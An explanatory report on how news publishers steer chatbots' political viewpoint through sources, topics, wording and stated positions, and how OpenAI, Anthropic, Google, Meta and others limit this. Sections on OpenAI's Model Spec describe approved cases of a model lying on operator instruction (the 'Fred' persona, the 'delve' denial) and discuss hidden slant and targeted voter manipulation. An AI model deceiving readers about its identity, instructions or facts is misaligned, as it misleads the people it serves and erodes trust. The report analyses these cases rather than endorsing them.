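# Limits on operators customizing a model's political and editorial viewpoint

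## What does it mean for a publisher to give a chatbot an editorial line?

Newspapers and other publishers increasingly offer chatbots that answer readers' questions about the news. Most build them on a language model that they pay to access from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A publisher usually has an editorial line, a settled political outlook that shows in what it covers, whom it cites, the words it uses and the positions it takes. The chatbot can take on that outlook, either because the publisher asks for it or because of how the product works. People disagree about how far the company that trained the model should allow this.

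### From question to answer

The AI developer is the company that trains the model and sets its base rules. The operator, here usually a publisher, is the business that builds a product on the model. The reader talks to the product and normally sees only that.

Suppose a reader types a question into a newspaper's app. The model receives the operator's standing instructions, called a system prompt, followed by the question. The system prompt might be one sentence or many pages. The operator's software also searches a store of articles and gives the model the best-matching passages. The model uses all of this to write an answer, which the app displays, typically with links to the articles and a few suggested follow-up questions. Engineers call this combination of searching and writing retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Publishers like it because it ties answers to articles that an editor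 has already approved.

Each party sees only part of that path. The reader sees the finished text. The operator sees its own instructions and articles but not the training, and the AI developer may not know what the operator has asked for. The model can also change without the operator being told. In the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *What We Learned Building a Chatbot for La Silla Vacía’s Newsroom Archive*, staff of the Colombian news site La Silla Vacía say that a prompt from an early experiment failed a month after it had worked well, because the company behind the model had changed the model without announcing it. When they later built a chatbot on their archive, they wrote a fixed set of questions with expected answers and reran it whenever they changed the prompt, the model or a setting.

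### Four levers

An operator can give a chatbot's answers a political line in four fairly distinct ways, and the AI developer's written rules may restrict any of them.

A publisher can choose which sources the chatbot may use. It can also control topics by choosing which questions the chatbot suggests or declines and which side issues it brings up. USA Today's chatbot DeeperDive offers readers ready-made questions, and an executive there told the news site Straight Arrow that most users stick to those instead of asking their own (*News publishers hope to beat AI chatbots at their own game*). The people who write the suggested questions therefore determine much of what readers discuss with the chatbot. Declining questions also limits what gets discussed. The US government's America.gov chatbot stopped addressing certain political questions soon after its launch, according to The Straits Times'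 *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

The operator can also choose the chatbot's wording and framing, such as whether it calls the same tax an "estate tax" or a "death tax". The operator can even have the chatbot assert positions, such as that a bill should pass.

Only the position lever requires the operator to state a political view to the model. For the source lever, the operator can use a list of websites. Documentation from the software project TanStack describes such a setting for the search tool sold by Perplexity, an AI search company, which lets the operator allow or block up to 20 web domains. An operator could allow only three conservative sites without mentioning politics to the model, so anyone checking the system prompt for bias would find none.

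### Slant from sources alone

On contested questions, a one-sided set of sources seems to produce one-sided answers. *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026) describes an experiment with articles on COVID-19 treatments, which the researchers sorted into opposing camps by patterns of vocabulary. When models answered questions from the retrieved articles, their answers took on the articles' outlook, even when the prompt didn't describe that outlook. The effect was stronger when it did. Salari and Amamou (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, found a similar transfer with a collection of 1,117 articles. It was strongest at moderate temperatures, temperature being the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. An engineer could therefore strengthen or weaken a slant while adjusting a setting that looks purely technical.

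A chatbot can acquire an editorial line without anyone intending it. Latanya Sweeney, who heads the Public Interest Tech Lab at the Harvard Kennedy School, makes this point in GIJN's *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting*. Newspapers write about a government department mostly when something has gone wrong there, so a chatbot that draws only on a paper's archive may describe the department mainly through its scandals.

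The best-known real case is Truth Search AI, which Trump Media & Technology Group, the owner of President Trump's social network Truth Social, launched in August 2025 using Perplexity's technology. Axios reporters put the same seven questions to it and to the free public version of Perplexity (*Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources*, 2025). Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven Truth Social answers, and the two versions shared no sources. Nine months later, a Columbia Journalism Review reporter asked Truth Search AI for the latest on the Iran war and got ten sources, all Fox News (*Going Nuclear*, 2026).

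But most of the paired answers Axios collected were similar in content. In *New chatbot on Trump’s Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him*, Harwell (2025) got the tool to say that the 2020 election was not stolen and that tariffs are a tax on Americans. When asked who the best president was, it said Barack Obama had the highest favourability of any living president, citing Fox News.

Axios's seven questions are a limited test of whether an operator can change a chatbot's viewpoint by choosing its sources. Six concerned matters of record, such as whether Hillary Clinton was ever charged with a crime, and the seventh was about a film. Fox News reports a criminal conviction as a conviction, like everyone else, so narrowing the sources to Fox changes little. Questions about what the government ought to do can't be settled by the record in the same way. The Truth Social tests show that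 an operator cannot easily change a chatbot's answers on matters of record by filtering websites, but they don't show how much the filter tilts answers on policy.

The model's own leanings can also affect its answers. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gave four models 21,727 American news articles, one at a time, and had them answer a question using only the article. Depending on the model, between 8 and 21 percent of the sentences had no support in the article or contradicted it. When the article came from a right-leaning outlet, a classifier labelled 63 percent of these unfaithful sentences left-leaning. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a conservative paper would get between 5 and 14 unfaithful, left-leaning sentences in every hundred. That estimate is probably too high, because the classifier had to label even bland sentences left or right,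 and because all four models were small and are now old. Still, the result suggests that the same source restriction may not work equally well for left-leaning and right-leaning papers.

### One question, two papers

An invented example shows how the levers stack up. A state legislature is considering a bill to raise the minimum wage. Two newspapers, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, run chatbots on the same model, and a reader asks each of them whether the minimum wage should rise. The two operators could write instructions like these:

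| Lever | Left-leaning paper | Right-leaning paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Use only articles from our archive. | Use only articles from our archive. |
| Topics | After answers about pay, suggest a question about the cost of living. | After answers about pay, suggest a question about local businesses. |
| Words | Describe the bill by what workers gain. | Describe the bill by what employers must do. |
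| Positions | We support the bill. Argue for it. | We oppose the bill. Argue against it. |

The source instruction is word for word the same. Suppose at first that it is the only one in force. The left-leaning paper has spent the year interviewing low-paid workers, and its chatbot answers:

> The bill would raise the state minimum wage in two steps *(fact)*. Several full-time workers earning the current minimum told the paper that they rely on food banks *(emphasis)*. Economists disagree about how many jobs an increase would eliminate *(fact)*.

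The right-leaning paper has spent the year interviewing shopkeepers:

> The bill would raise the state minimum wage in two steps *(fact)*. Several restaurant owners told the paper that they would cut shifts if it passed *(emphasis)*. Economists disagree about how many jobs an increase would eliminate *(fact)*.

Both answers would pass a fact-check. The sentences marked as emphasis are as true as the others. They count as emphasis because they push the reader towards one side and the other paper's chatbot leaves them out. Neither answer includes an opinion on whether the wage should rise, though most readers could guess where each paper stands.

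With the other three instructions switched on, the left-leaning paper's answer becomes:

> The bill would give the state's lowest-paid workers a raise in two steps *(fact, with emphasis in the wording)*. Several full-time workers on the current minimum told the paper that they rely on food banks *(emphasis)*. Economists disagree about how many jobs an increase would cost *(fact)*. The minimum wage should rise, because nobody who works full time should need charity to eat *(opinion)*. You could ask next: how fast have rents gone up since the last increase? *(emphasis)*

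And the right-leaning paper's:

> The bill would force employers to pay more, in two steps *(fact, with emphasis in the wording)*. Several restaurant owners told the paper that they would cut shifts if it passed *(emphasis)*. Economists disagree about how many jobs an increase would cost *(fact)*. The minimum wage should stay where it is, because the state should not outlaw a job that someone is willing to take *(opinion)*. You could ask next: which local businesses have closed since the last increase? *(emphasis)*

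A stated opinion is the easiest part of an editorial line to spot, and arguably the least deceptive, because a reader who disagrees knows what to disagree with. A milder form is to attribute the opinion. "This paper's editorial board supports the bill" is a statement of fact about the board, whereas "the minimum wage should rise" is the chatbot arguing in its own voice. A publisher could also use its control over topics more harshly, by telling the chatbot to leave out the dispute among economists. The remaining factual sentences would still be true, but the reader would lose the one that hinted at another side.

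Telling fact from emphasis is harder in real articles. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, built a test from 1,907 news stories, each covered by one article from a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning outlet. They broke answers drawn from each article into about 71,400 single facts. Some 47,000 of these appeared in more than one outlet's coverage. Only about 5,200, or 7 percent, counted as slanted, meaning true but selected or placed to sway the reader. So partisan outlets covering the same event report mostly the same facts, and a small share of what they report is slanted by emphasis. Which facts count as slanted is also debatable. When five people judged a sample, their agreement was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

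The researchers then gave models all three articles at once. The answers repeated between 41 and 66 percent of the slanted facts, depending on the model and the outlet's side, so a good part of the emphasis survived even when the models also had the opposing articles. The researchers did not test an archive from one side only, which is what most publishers' chatbots use, but more of the slant would probably get through in that case.

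A short instruction to be neutral did not help much and mostly made one model's answers less informative. Slanted facts fell from 10 to 7 percent of the content, but coverage of the unslanted facts also fell, from 54 to 43 percent, and the model still repeated roughly the same share of each side's slanted facts. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, well short of the best systems of late 2026, which may do better.

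### What publishers have built

Real products are harder to analyze than the invented ones because operators rarely publish their instructions. No system prompt has become public for any of the five chatbots described here. A spokesman for Perplexity, which supplies the technology behind Truth Search AI, first told Harwell that Truth Social had limited the tool's sources. He then corrected himself to say that it probably had, since Perplexity does not see what operators do with its technology. Trump Media did not mention any restriction when it announced the tool.

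Hamilton, which the New York Post launched in August 2026, comes closest to being a mainstream newspaper's chatbot with a declared character. It runs on Google's Gemini models. New York Post Media Group's press release, *The Future of News Has a Name* (2026), promises answers "in The Post's signature voice", built from Post articles that become searchable within seconds of publication. The company also states there that Hamilton "does not generate original news reporting or editorial perspectives". It therefore says that it shapes the chatbot's sources and wording but not its positions. Whether this is true depends partly on whether the search answers draw on the paper's opinion columns as well as its reporting, which the release leaves unclear. The Post's technology chief told Axios, in *New York Post launches "Hamilton" AI chatbot*, that the paper controls the "editorial boundaries" while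 Google supplies the models and the search. The Post does not appear to have published those boundaries.

The Washington Post's Ask The Post AI is older and more limited in what it will answer. According to the paper's launch text, which appears in infoDOCKET's *Experimental Research Tools* (2024), it draws on newsroom articles published since 2016 and gives no answer if it finds nothing relevant enough. An executive at Arc XP, the Post's technology arm, told Straight Arrow that it has "a bias of not having an answer". That threshold exists for accuracy, but it also restricts the chatbot to topics the newsroom has covered. Arc XP has begun selling the same product to other publishers, so papers with quite different politics may end up using the same design. No statement from the Post about the chatbot's political viewpoint has surfaced.

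Nor has one for DeeperDive, which the advertising firm Taboola built for USA Today. Every answer links to the paper's articles. Staff regularly audit the answers, but the standard they describe is accuracy, which both papers' first answers in the minimum-wage example would have met.

NewsGuard AI differs from the other chatbots because its operator promises to treat opposing political views equally. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, launched it in June 2026. It answers only from about 12,000 sources that the company's journalists have rated as reliable, out of more than 36,000 they have assessed. The approved list includes opinion sites from across the political spectrum. In its announcement, NewsGuard (2026) credits "41 editorial safeguards" with keeping answers even-handed, but does not list them there. The operator is again controlling answers through its choice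 of sources, this time selecting them for reliability. Readers who trust NewsGuard's ratings will see this as a quality filter, but those who think the ratings favour one side will see a larger version of what Truth Social appears to have done. It is hard to show them otherwise without knowing what the 41 safeguards are.

### How many people get news this way

According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 percent of people across the countries surveyed use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent call AI their main source of news. Use is highest in the youngest age group, at 17 percent, compared with 5 percent in the oldest. It is also above average among people who place themselves very far to the left (16 percent) or very far to the right (15 percent). Forty-four percent of people who use chatbots trust the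 news they provide, compared with 17 percent of those who don't use them.

These figures cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. There seems to be no comparable figure for publishers' own chatbots, whose audience is presumably much smaller.

In the survey, 4 percent of all respondents across 27 countries said they often or always click through to a chatbot's sources. Only 9 percent of respondents use chatbots for news, so the share among those users is somewhere above 40 percent, though people may well overstate how often they check. Straight Arrow misreported the figure as 4 percent of people who use chatbots. Clicking through matters because the source list is often the only visible sign of a publisher's choice of sources, and a reader who never looks at it cannot notice that all ten links lead to Fox News.

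## What do AI companies' rules let a publisher change?

An AI developer can limit what publishers do with its model by training it to keep to certain behaviour regardless of the system prompt, and by attaching conditions to the contract under which a publisher buys access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents about how they want their models to behave, and both treat political balance as a default that an operator may switch off. They differ much more over whether an operator may have the model mislead the reader.

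### OpenAI's chain of command

Part of OpenAI's Model Spec explains the company's aims to the public, and the rest gives instructions to the model. In the 27 October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority.

- Root: rules that hold in every conversation, mostly prohibitions on things like contributing to catastrophic risks or breaking the law. Not even OpenAI's own messages to the model can override them.
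- System: rules that OpenAI can vary between products or kinds of user, for instance by age.
- Developer: instructions from the business that builds on the model. "Developer" is OpenAI's word for the operator.
- User: whatever the reader asks for, along with a set of defaults that readers and operators can override if they do so explicitly.
- Guideline: weaker defaults that context alone can override. OpenAI's example is a request to talk like a realistic pirate, which is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

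The labels are confusing in one respect. A newspaper's system prompt has developer authority, because OpenAI reserves the system level for itself.

Instructions in articles that the newspaper's software retrieves normally have no authority over the model. If the archive contains a column urging everyone to oppose the minimum wage bill, the model should treat the column as information for its answer, not as an order. This protects the chatbot from instructions hidden in a web page, but it does little to prevent slant, because a one-sided archive can bias an answer without containing any instructions.

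OpenAI deliberately keeps the number of root-level rules small. It expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, used by people with very different aims, and it trusts that operators who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a broader reason: the company does not want control over AI to end up with a few people. The market argument works best for restrictions that users notice, such as repeated refusals to answer. It is weaker for a slant, since readers who haven't noticed it have no reason to leave.

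OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the chain of command was "fundamentally unchanged" and that user-level rules can still be explicitly overridden. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can still take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively.

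So the structure that matters to a publisher appears to remain in place, but OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions changes to "some behavioral defaults" without naming them. The examples below come from the October 2025 edition, and OpenAI may have reworded or dropped some since.

### Balance as a default

Under the Spec's main rule on political neutrality, "Assume an objective point of view", the model should answer factual questions from reliable evidence. It should answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by laying out the relevant context without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental human rights, where the model should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. On topics with several serious positions, it should present the strongest arguments for each and give each position space in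 proportion to its acceptance and the evidence behind it. It should also avoid subjective terms unless quoting someone.

In one of OpenAI's worked examples, which is similar to the minimum wage question, someone asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The approved answer gives only the arguments for an increase (revenue for public services and fairness) and the arguments against it (the risks to investment and of wealthy people moving their money abroad).

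This rule has user-level authority, which means that both the operator and the reader can override it, and the operator outranks the reader. If a newspaper has told the model to argue against the bill and a reader asks for both sides, the model should follow the newspaper's instruction unless it concludes that the newspaper would not mind a balanced answer. In a comment beside the rule, OpenAI explains that it chose this level because the assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", and the user level lets people customize the model "to match preferred viewpoints".

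The most relevant example for publishers is about affirmative action. When a user asks the model whether it believes in affirmative action and there are no other instructions, OpenAI approves two replies. The model can say it has no opinion and offer to present several perspectives, or it can summarize the cases for and against. If the operator then adds an instruction to answer from the point of view of someone who opposes affirmative action, the approved answer begins with "No" and argues that the policy fights discrimination by discriminating. With that instruction in place, a neutral reply would violate OpenAI's rules.

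OpenAI acknowledges in its comment on the example that the user "may not be aware that the developer has overridden the default stance". It says that operators generally have broad latitude to do this, but warns that some kinds of intentional deception breach its usage policies. The example doesn't require the operator to tell the user about the override, and the approved answer contains no hint of it.

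The operator must be explicit, though, and this affects the four levers from the previous section unequally. "We oppose the bill. Argue against it" clearly qualifies, and so does an instruction to say "death tax". A prompt that says only "You are the assistant of a conservative newspaper" is harder to classify. It names an outlet with known views but includes no instruction to share them, so on a strict reading the model should stay balanced. The 2026 rewrite may make this less clear, because OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* stresses that models should understand people's intentions in situations that their instructions do not address. A model could reasonably infer that a conservative newspaper wants conservative answers, or just as reasonably that it wants impartial answers about the news and leaves opinion to its columnists.

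Operators have even more freedom to restrict topics. OpenAI argues, under the heading "No topic is off limits", that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject "is itself a form of agenda". Its example of a violation is a chatbot that responds to a question about Tiananmen Square with a pleasant description of the square. But the rule is only a guideline, the weakest level, so an operator can easily switch it off. An operator could instruct an OpenAI model to stop answering certain political questions, as the US government's America.gov chatbot did, without conflicting with this part of the Spec.

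The rule "Don't have an agenda" does not, as worded, stop a publisher from giving the model a political line. It forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of an agenda "of its own", and the methods it lists include concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis and leaving out certain viewpoints. A newspaper applies its editorial line mostly through these same methods, but a line the newspaper supplies is not the model's own agenda.

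### Lying on an operator's instructions

In the October 2025 Spec, facts mostly have no stronger protection than balance. The rule "Do not lie", which covers false statements and misleading omissions, is also at user level. An operator can override it with an explicit instruction, but not through hints or context.

OpenAI illustrates this with a chatbot named Fred. The operator has built Fred on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and tells it to deflect or say it doesn't know if users ask which model it runs on. A user asks whether Fred is powered by GPT-4 and tells it to ignore any instructions about hiding its identity. In the approved reply, Fred tells a small lie, saying that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. OpenAI comments that the model should comply with operators' requests "without trying to police the truth", and again says that misleading people may violate its usage policies.

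Fred's lie concerns a commercial secret, and OpenAI gives no example of an operator ordering a lie about politics, but the rule is general. Suppose a newspaper instructs the model to leave out the fact that economists disagree about the minimum wage, or to say that they all agree. Read literally, the rules let that instruction override the honesty rule, as Fred's does. One of the higher rules, such as those on illegal conduct or manipulation, might stop the model, but it is not obvious that a single misleading sentence about economists would trigger any of them. The contract may well forbid the instruction, but OpenAI can enforce it only if it finds out.

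The Spec also covers readers who ask about the instructions themselves. When a user probes for confidential information, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the secret. In OpenAI's example, a confidential message from the company bans the word "delve", and a user demands to know, yes or no, whether the model has seen certain text recently. The approved answer is no, which OpenAI labels "a lie of commission". If an operator gives the same ban without marking it confidential, the model should admit that it can't use the word.

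This gives one line in a newspaper's prompt surprising influence. If the newspaper writes only "We oppose the bill," a reader who asks the chatbot whether it was told to oppose the bill should get an honest answer. If the newspaper adds that the instruction is strictly confidential, the reader should expect a refusal, and in an extreme case a denial. OpenAI says such cases are very rare and usually come from users trying to trick the model. A reader who wonders whether a newspaper's chatbot is taking sides does not fit that description well.

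### What an operator cannot change at OpenAI

OpenAI has a few "red-line principles" that apply to every use of its models. One prohibits using the models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in the 2026 rewrite.

An earlier edition, from February 2025, had a more specific rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. The rule allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience but prohibited content designed to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz listed it apart from the rules that users could change. It had the highest level of authority, then called Platform. OpenAI renamed that level Root in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes up to August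 2026 record no change to the political rule.

The line between general and targeted persuasion seems workable for a newspaper. A chatbot that gives every reader the same argument against the minimum wage bill is doing what an editorial does. But a chatbot can also learn that a reader is 67 and worried about money, and adjust the argument to frighten that reader, which a printed editorial cannot do. Ordinary personalization falls between these cases. Many chatbots already adapt to what they know about a person, and the wording leaves room for disagreement about when adapting an argument becomes exploiting someone.

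ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product, has stricter rules. OpenAI promises that no customization in its consumer products will override any principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. On objectivity, it says that the model must not let a third party's customization "introduce biases or omissions" that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. It also promises to tell users about significant changes to the model's behaviour. OpenAI only encourages operators who buy access to the model to do the same, since the rules "may not make sense in all cases". In effect, it leaves readers who want neutrality the option of using ChatGPT instead.

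The rules are less clear when a newspaper builds a chatbot inside ChatGPT, as a custom GPT. The newspaper is then an operator working within a consumer product covered by the stricter promise. The promise about bias applies "where objectivity is expected", and readers arguably don't expect objectivity from a chatbot called the Conservative Gazette's opinion assistant. The same chatbot would be much harder to defend if it were called "News Helper".

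OpenAI acknowledges in both editions that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The affirmative action example therefore describes what OpenAI wants its models to do, and how reliably they do it has to be tested separately.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic mainly explains values and reasons and relies on Claude to weigh them, with a short list of absolute prohibitions, whereas OpenAI mainly ranks rules. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's October rewrite, if anything, widened the contrast. Anthropic's approach makes Claude's behaviour somewhat harder for a publisher to predict from the text alone, because more of it depends on judgment.

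Anthropic compares the operator to an employer whom Claude trusts a good deal but not unconditionally. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even an unstated one. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. A newspaper that wants its chatbot to reflect its editorial line has an obvious business reason, so most of the instructions in the minimum wage example should easily meet this standard.

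Anthropic's default is much like OpenAI's. The company wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Like a professional who deals with the public, it should not volunteer political opinions. Operators may wish to change these defaults, and Anthropic says Claude should generally accommodate them within the limits set by the rest of its constitution.

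The two companies differ on those limits. Under Anthropic's text, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, and an operator cannot switch this off. That rule covers white lies and false impressions that Claude deliberately creates through technically true statements or selective framing. OpenAI's honesty rule also covers misleading omissions, but an operator can override it.

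The ban on misleading framing could cause trouble for a newspaper if applied strictly. The right-leaning paper's first answer in the minimum wage example was accurate but left out the workers who rely on food banks. It gave a false impression to anyone who took it for a full summary, though probably not to a reader who knew it was one newspaper's case against the bill.

Anthropic's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so Claude is not lying when it argues an assigned side, writes a persuasive essay or answers within a framework that is clear from the context. A chatbot that openly speaks for the newspaper's editorial board fits that exception. An unlabelled one that says "the minimum wage should stay where it is" fits it less well, because the reader may not know that Claude is arguing a position it was assigned. Anthropic doesn't discuss this case. Labelling the chatbot would be safer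 for the publisher, although the passage on political defaults doesn't require a label.

Fred would also have to answer differently. Claude may take on a persona with another name and decline to say which company's model is behind the product. It should not directly deny being Claude, and "I'm not sure" comes close to a denial when Claude does know. The same principle applies to the newspaper's instructions. Claude can keep a system prompt confidential, but it should not tell the reader that it has none, even if instructed to. A reader who asks whether Claude has instructions should therefore learn that it does, but would not learn what is in them. Since nearly every commercial chatbot has a system prompt, the reader learns less from this than it may seem.

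Anthropic also has a short list of protections for users that operators cannot remove. Under one of them, Claude should always tell people what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. This slightly limits a publisher's control over topics. A newspaper can forbid its chatbot to discuss a scandal involving the paper's owner, but the chatbot should say it can't discuss the matter instead of pretending there is nothing to discuss.

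The rules also prohibit manipulation, which for Anthropic means influencing people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. Appeals to emotion are acceptable when they are accurate and relevant, so the story of the worker at the food bank would be acceptable if it is true and relevant to the wage.

Anthropic also asks Claude not to help individuals or small groups gain power illegitimately, for example by manipulating elections through fraud, voter suppression or large-scale disinformation. Partisan journalism falls far short of that, but the limit could matter if the operator were a government-run broadcaster that used a chatbot to spread false claims about an opposition party during an election.

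### What the contract adds

Usage policies, by contrast, bind the operator as a condition of access. The developer can cut off an operator who breaks them, but the model may still allow the forbidden use. OpenAI relies on its policies more than Anthropic does, since its comments on both the affirmative action and Fred examples leave deception to be handled by those policies.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services for political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, and discouraging people from voting. They also prohibit deceit and impersonation. As a result, two operators with the same system prompt can be treated differently. A newspaper that has its chatbot argue for the minimum wage bill is probably expressing an editorial opinion. A campaign group that does the same is probably campaigning or lobbying, which breaks the policies even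 though under the Model Spec the model should comply. The model often cannot tell which of them it is working for.

Newspapers endorse candidates, and some run what they call campaigns to change the law. If a newspaper's chatbot told readers in the week before an election to vote for the paper's candidate, it would be repeating what the paper prints, but it would also look a lot like political campaigning. OpenAI's policy has no exception for the press that would settle whether this is allowed.

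In September 2025, Anthropic replaced its general ban on campaign and lobbying content with a policy that allows ordinary political writing but still prohibits deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters for campaigns. A campaign group can therefore do more with Claude than with OpenAI's models, provided it is honest and doesn't tailor its messages to profiles of individual voters.

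Anthropic's policy also treats journalistic content that a business generates automatically and publishes to outside readers as a high-risk use. A qualified person must review such content before publication, and the business must disclose that AI was involved. Prior review makes sense for articles, but no editor can review each chatbot answer in the second before it appears. Either live answers fall outside the provision or most newspaper chatbots could not comply with it. The disclosure requirement covers only the use of AI, so a chatbot can meet it without revealing that it has been told to oppose a bill.

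### Google, xAI, Meta and Mistral

Other developers publish far less about what an operator may do with a model's political outlook. Google is the most relevant of them because the New York Post built Hamilton on its Gemini models. Google's Prohibited Use Policy for generative AI, revised in December 2024, bans deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes that are meant to deceive. An openly partisan but truthful chatbot would break neither rule. Google aims for its own Gemini app to present political topics in a balanced way unless the user asks for a particular view, but this sets no limit on what the Post may do with Hamilton.

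xAI began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok in 2025, after an unauthorized change had caused Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A prompt from July 2025 told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. These prompts are useful for seeing how a developer gives its own product a political character, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives operators a comparable duty to publish theirs. They do not set limits for a newspaper that builds on the model.

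Meta has released many of its Llama models as downloads, with an acceptable use policy that prohibits promoting disinformation, impersonating people without their consent and passing off the model's output as human. When it launched Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta said it wanted the model to articulate both sides of contentious issues. That goal, like the political bias scores that developers publish, concerns how a model behaves before a publisher changes it.

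The French company Mistral has released several models under the Apache 2.0 licence, an open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. A publisher that downloads a model can write a system prompt and also train the model further on its own archive, and this training may weaken limits that the developer trained in. The developer doesn't see the conversations and has no account to suspend, though Meta's licence gives Meta a legal claim against someone who breaks its policy.

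### How the rules treat particular instructions

The entries for OpenAI combine OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec and usage policies, and the entries for Anthropic combine Anthropic's constitution and usage policy. Only a few of these instructions match an example a company has published, so most entries apply a general rule to a new case.

| Instruction from the publisher | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta |
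|---|---|---|---|
| Use only articles from our archive. | The model should comply. | The model should comply. | No specific rule |
| Do not discuss our owner's court case. | The model should comply. | The model should comply, but tell readers that it can't help with the subject. | No specific rule |
| Call the estate tax a "death tax". | The model should comply; neutral wording is a default. | The model should generally comply; neutral wording is a default. | No specific rule |
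| We oppose the bill. Argue against it. | The model should comply, and a neutral answer is a violation. | The model should generally comply; an openly labelled chatbot is the safest case. | No specific rule |
| Leave out that economists disagree. | The model may comply, because an explicit instruction overrides the honesty default. The contract may forbid it. | Doubtful; the model should refuse if the omission would mislead readers. | Depends on whether it amounts to deception or disinformation |
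| Say that the bill has already become law. (It has not.) | The honesty default gives way, but other rules may apply. The contract forbids deceit. | The model should refuse. | Google forbids it if the aim is to deceive; Meta's Llama policy forbids disinformation. |
| Tell readers that you have no instructions. | The model may comply. | The model should refuse, but may keep the contents secret. | No specific rule |
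| Urge readers to vote for our candidate. | The model may comply, but the contract forbids political campaigning. | The model may comply if it is honest and does not target particular voters. | No specific rule against open advocacy |
| Work out what each reader fears and use it to change their vote. | The model should refuse. | The model should refuse, and the contract forbids targeting voters. | No specific rule unless the messages deceive |

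## Do models follow the political line they are given?

Models mostly follow the political line they are given, at least at the start of a conversation. Recent models change their political answers a great deal when a system prompt specifies whose views to hold, which researchers call steerability. The effect seems weaker in free text than on questionnaires. Models also shift towards the reader's views, and an update from the AI developer can change a chatbot's politics even if the publisher's prompt stays the same.

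### Where the default comes from

A model has political tendencies before any publisher customizes it. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, traces them to several stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. It then learns from examples how to respond to questions. Human raters also rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. The raters use their own judgment as well as written guidelines, which have to define a good answer about abortion, for instance.

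The text that models are trained on seems to lean left. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) summarizes work by Ceron and colleagues (2025), who ran a left-right classifier over the political content in training data and found that most of it was left-leaning. Developers then try to correct for this. Anthropic says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that since early 2024 it has rewarded Claude for matching written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could tell whether it was conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views. That might make Claude slightly reluctant to write editorials, although Anthropic also wants it to make the best case for most viewpoints on request.

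A system prompt leaves all this training in place. The model usually follows explicit instructions, because it has learned to, but its trained habits shape its answers on anything the instructions don't cover. If a newspaper's prompt covers the minimum wage but not immigration, the model's answers on immigration will depend largely on those habits.

That default is usually left of centre on questionnaires. Timoneda cites an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. The pattern also appears outside the United States. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) found that six commercial models agreed most with Germany's left and green parties. Stephanie Brandl says in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used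 for political advice* (2026) that every chatbot her team gave a Danish candidate test scored at or left of the centre.

### How testers score slant

Questionnaires poorly reflect how people use chatbots, so developers and newspapers have built tests that call for written answers. Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that ask for opposite things on the same topic. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of one prompt asking the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and another asking it to argue that the law weakens healthcare.

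Suppose a model answers the first prompt with three detailed paragraphs. It answers the second with four bullet points and a remark that many experts see the law differently. Another model then grades the two answers on three measures:

- Even-handedness: the pair fails, because one side got much more depth than the other.
- Opposing perspectives: the second answer counts, because it mentions the other side. The first doesn't.
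- Refusals: none, since the model attempted both tasks.

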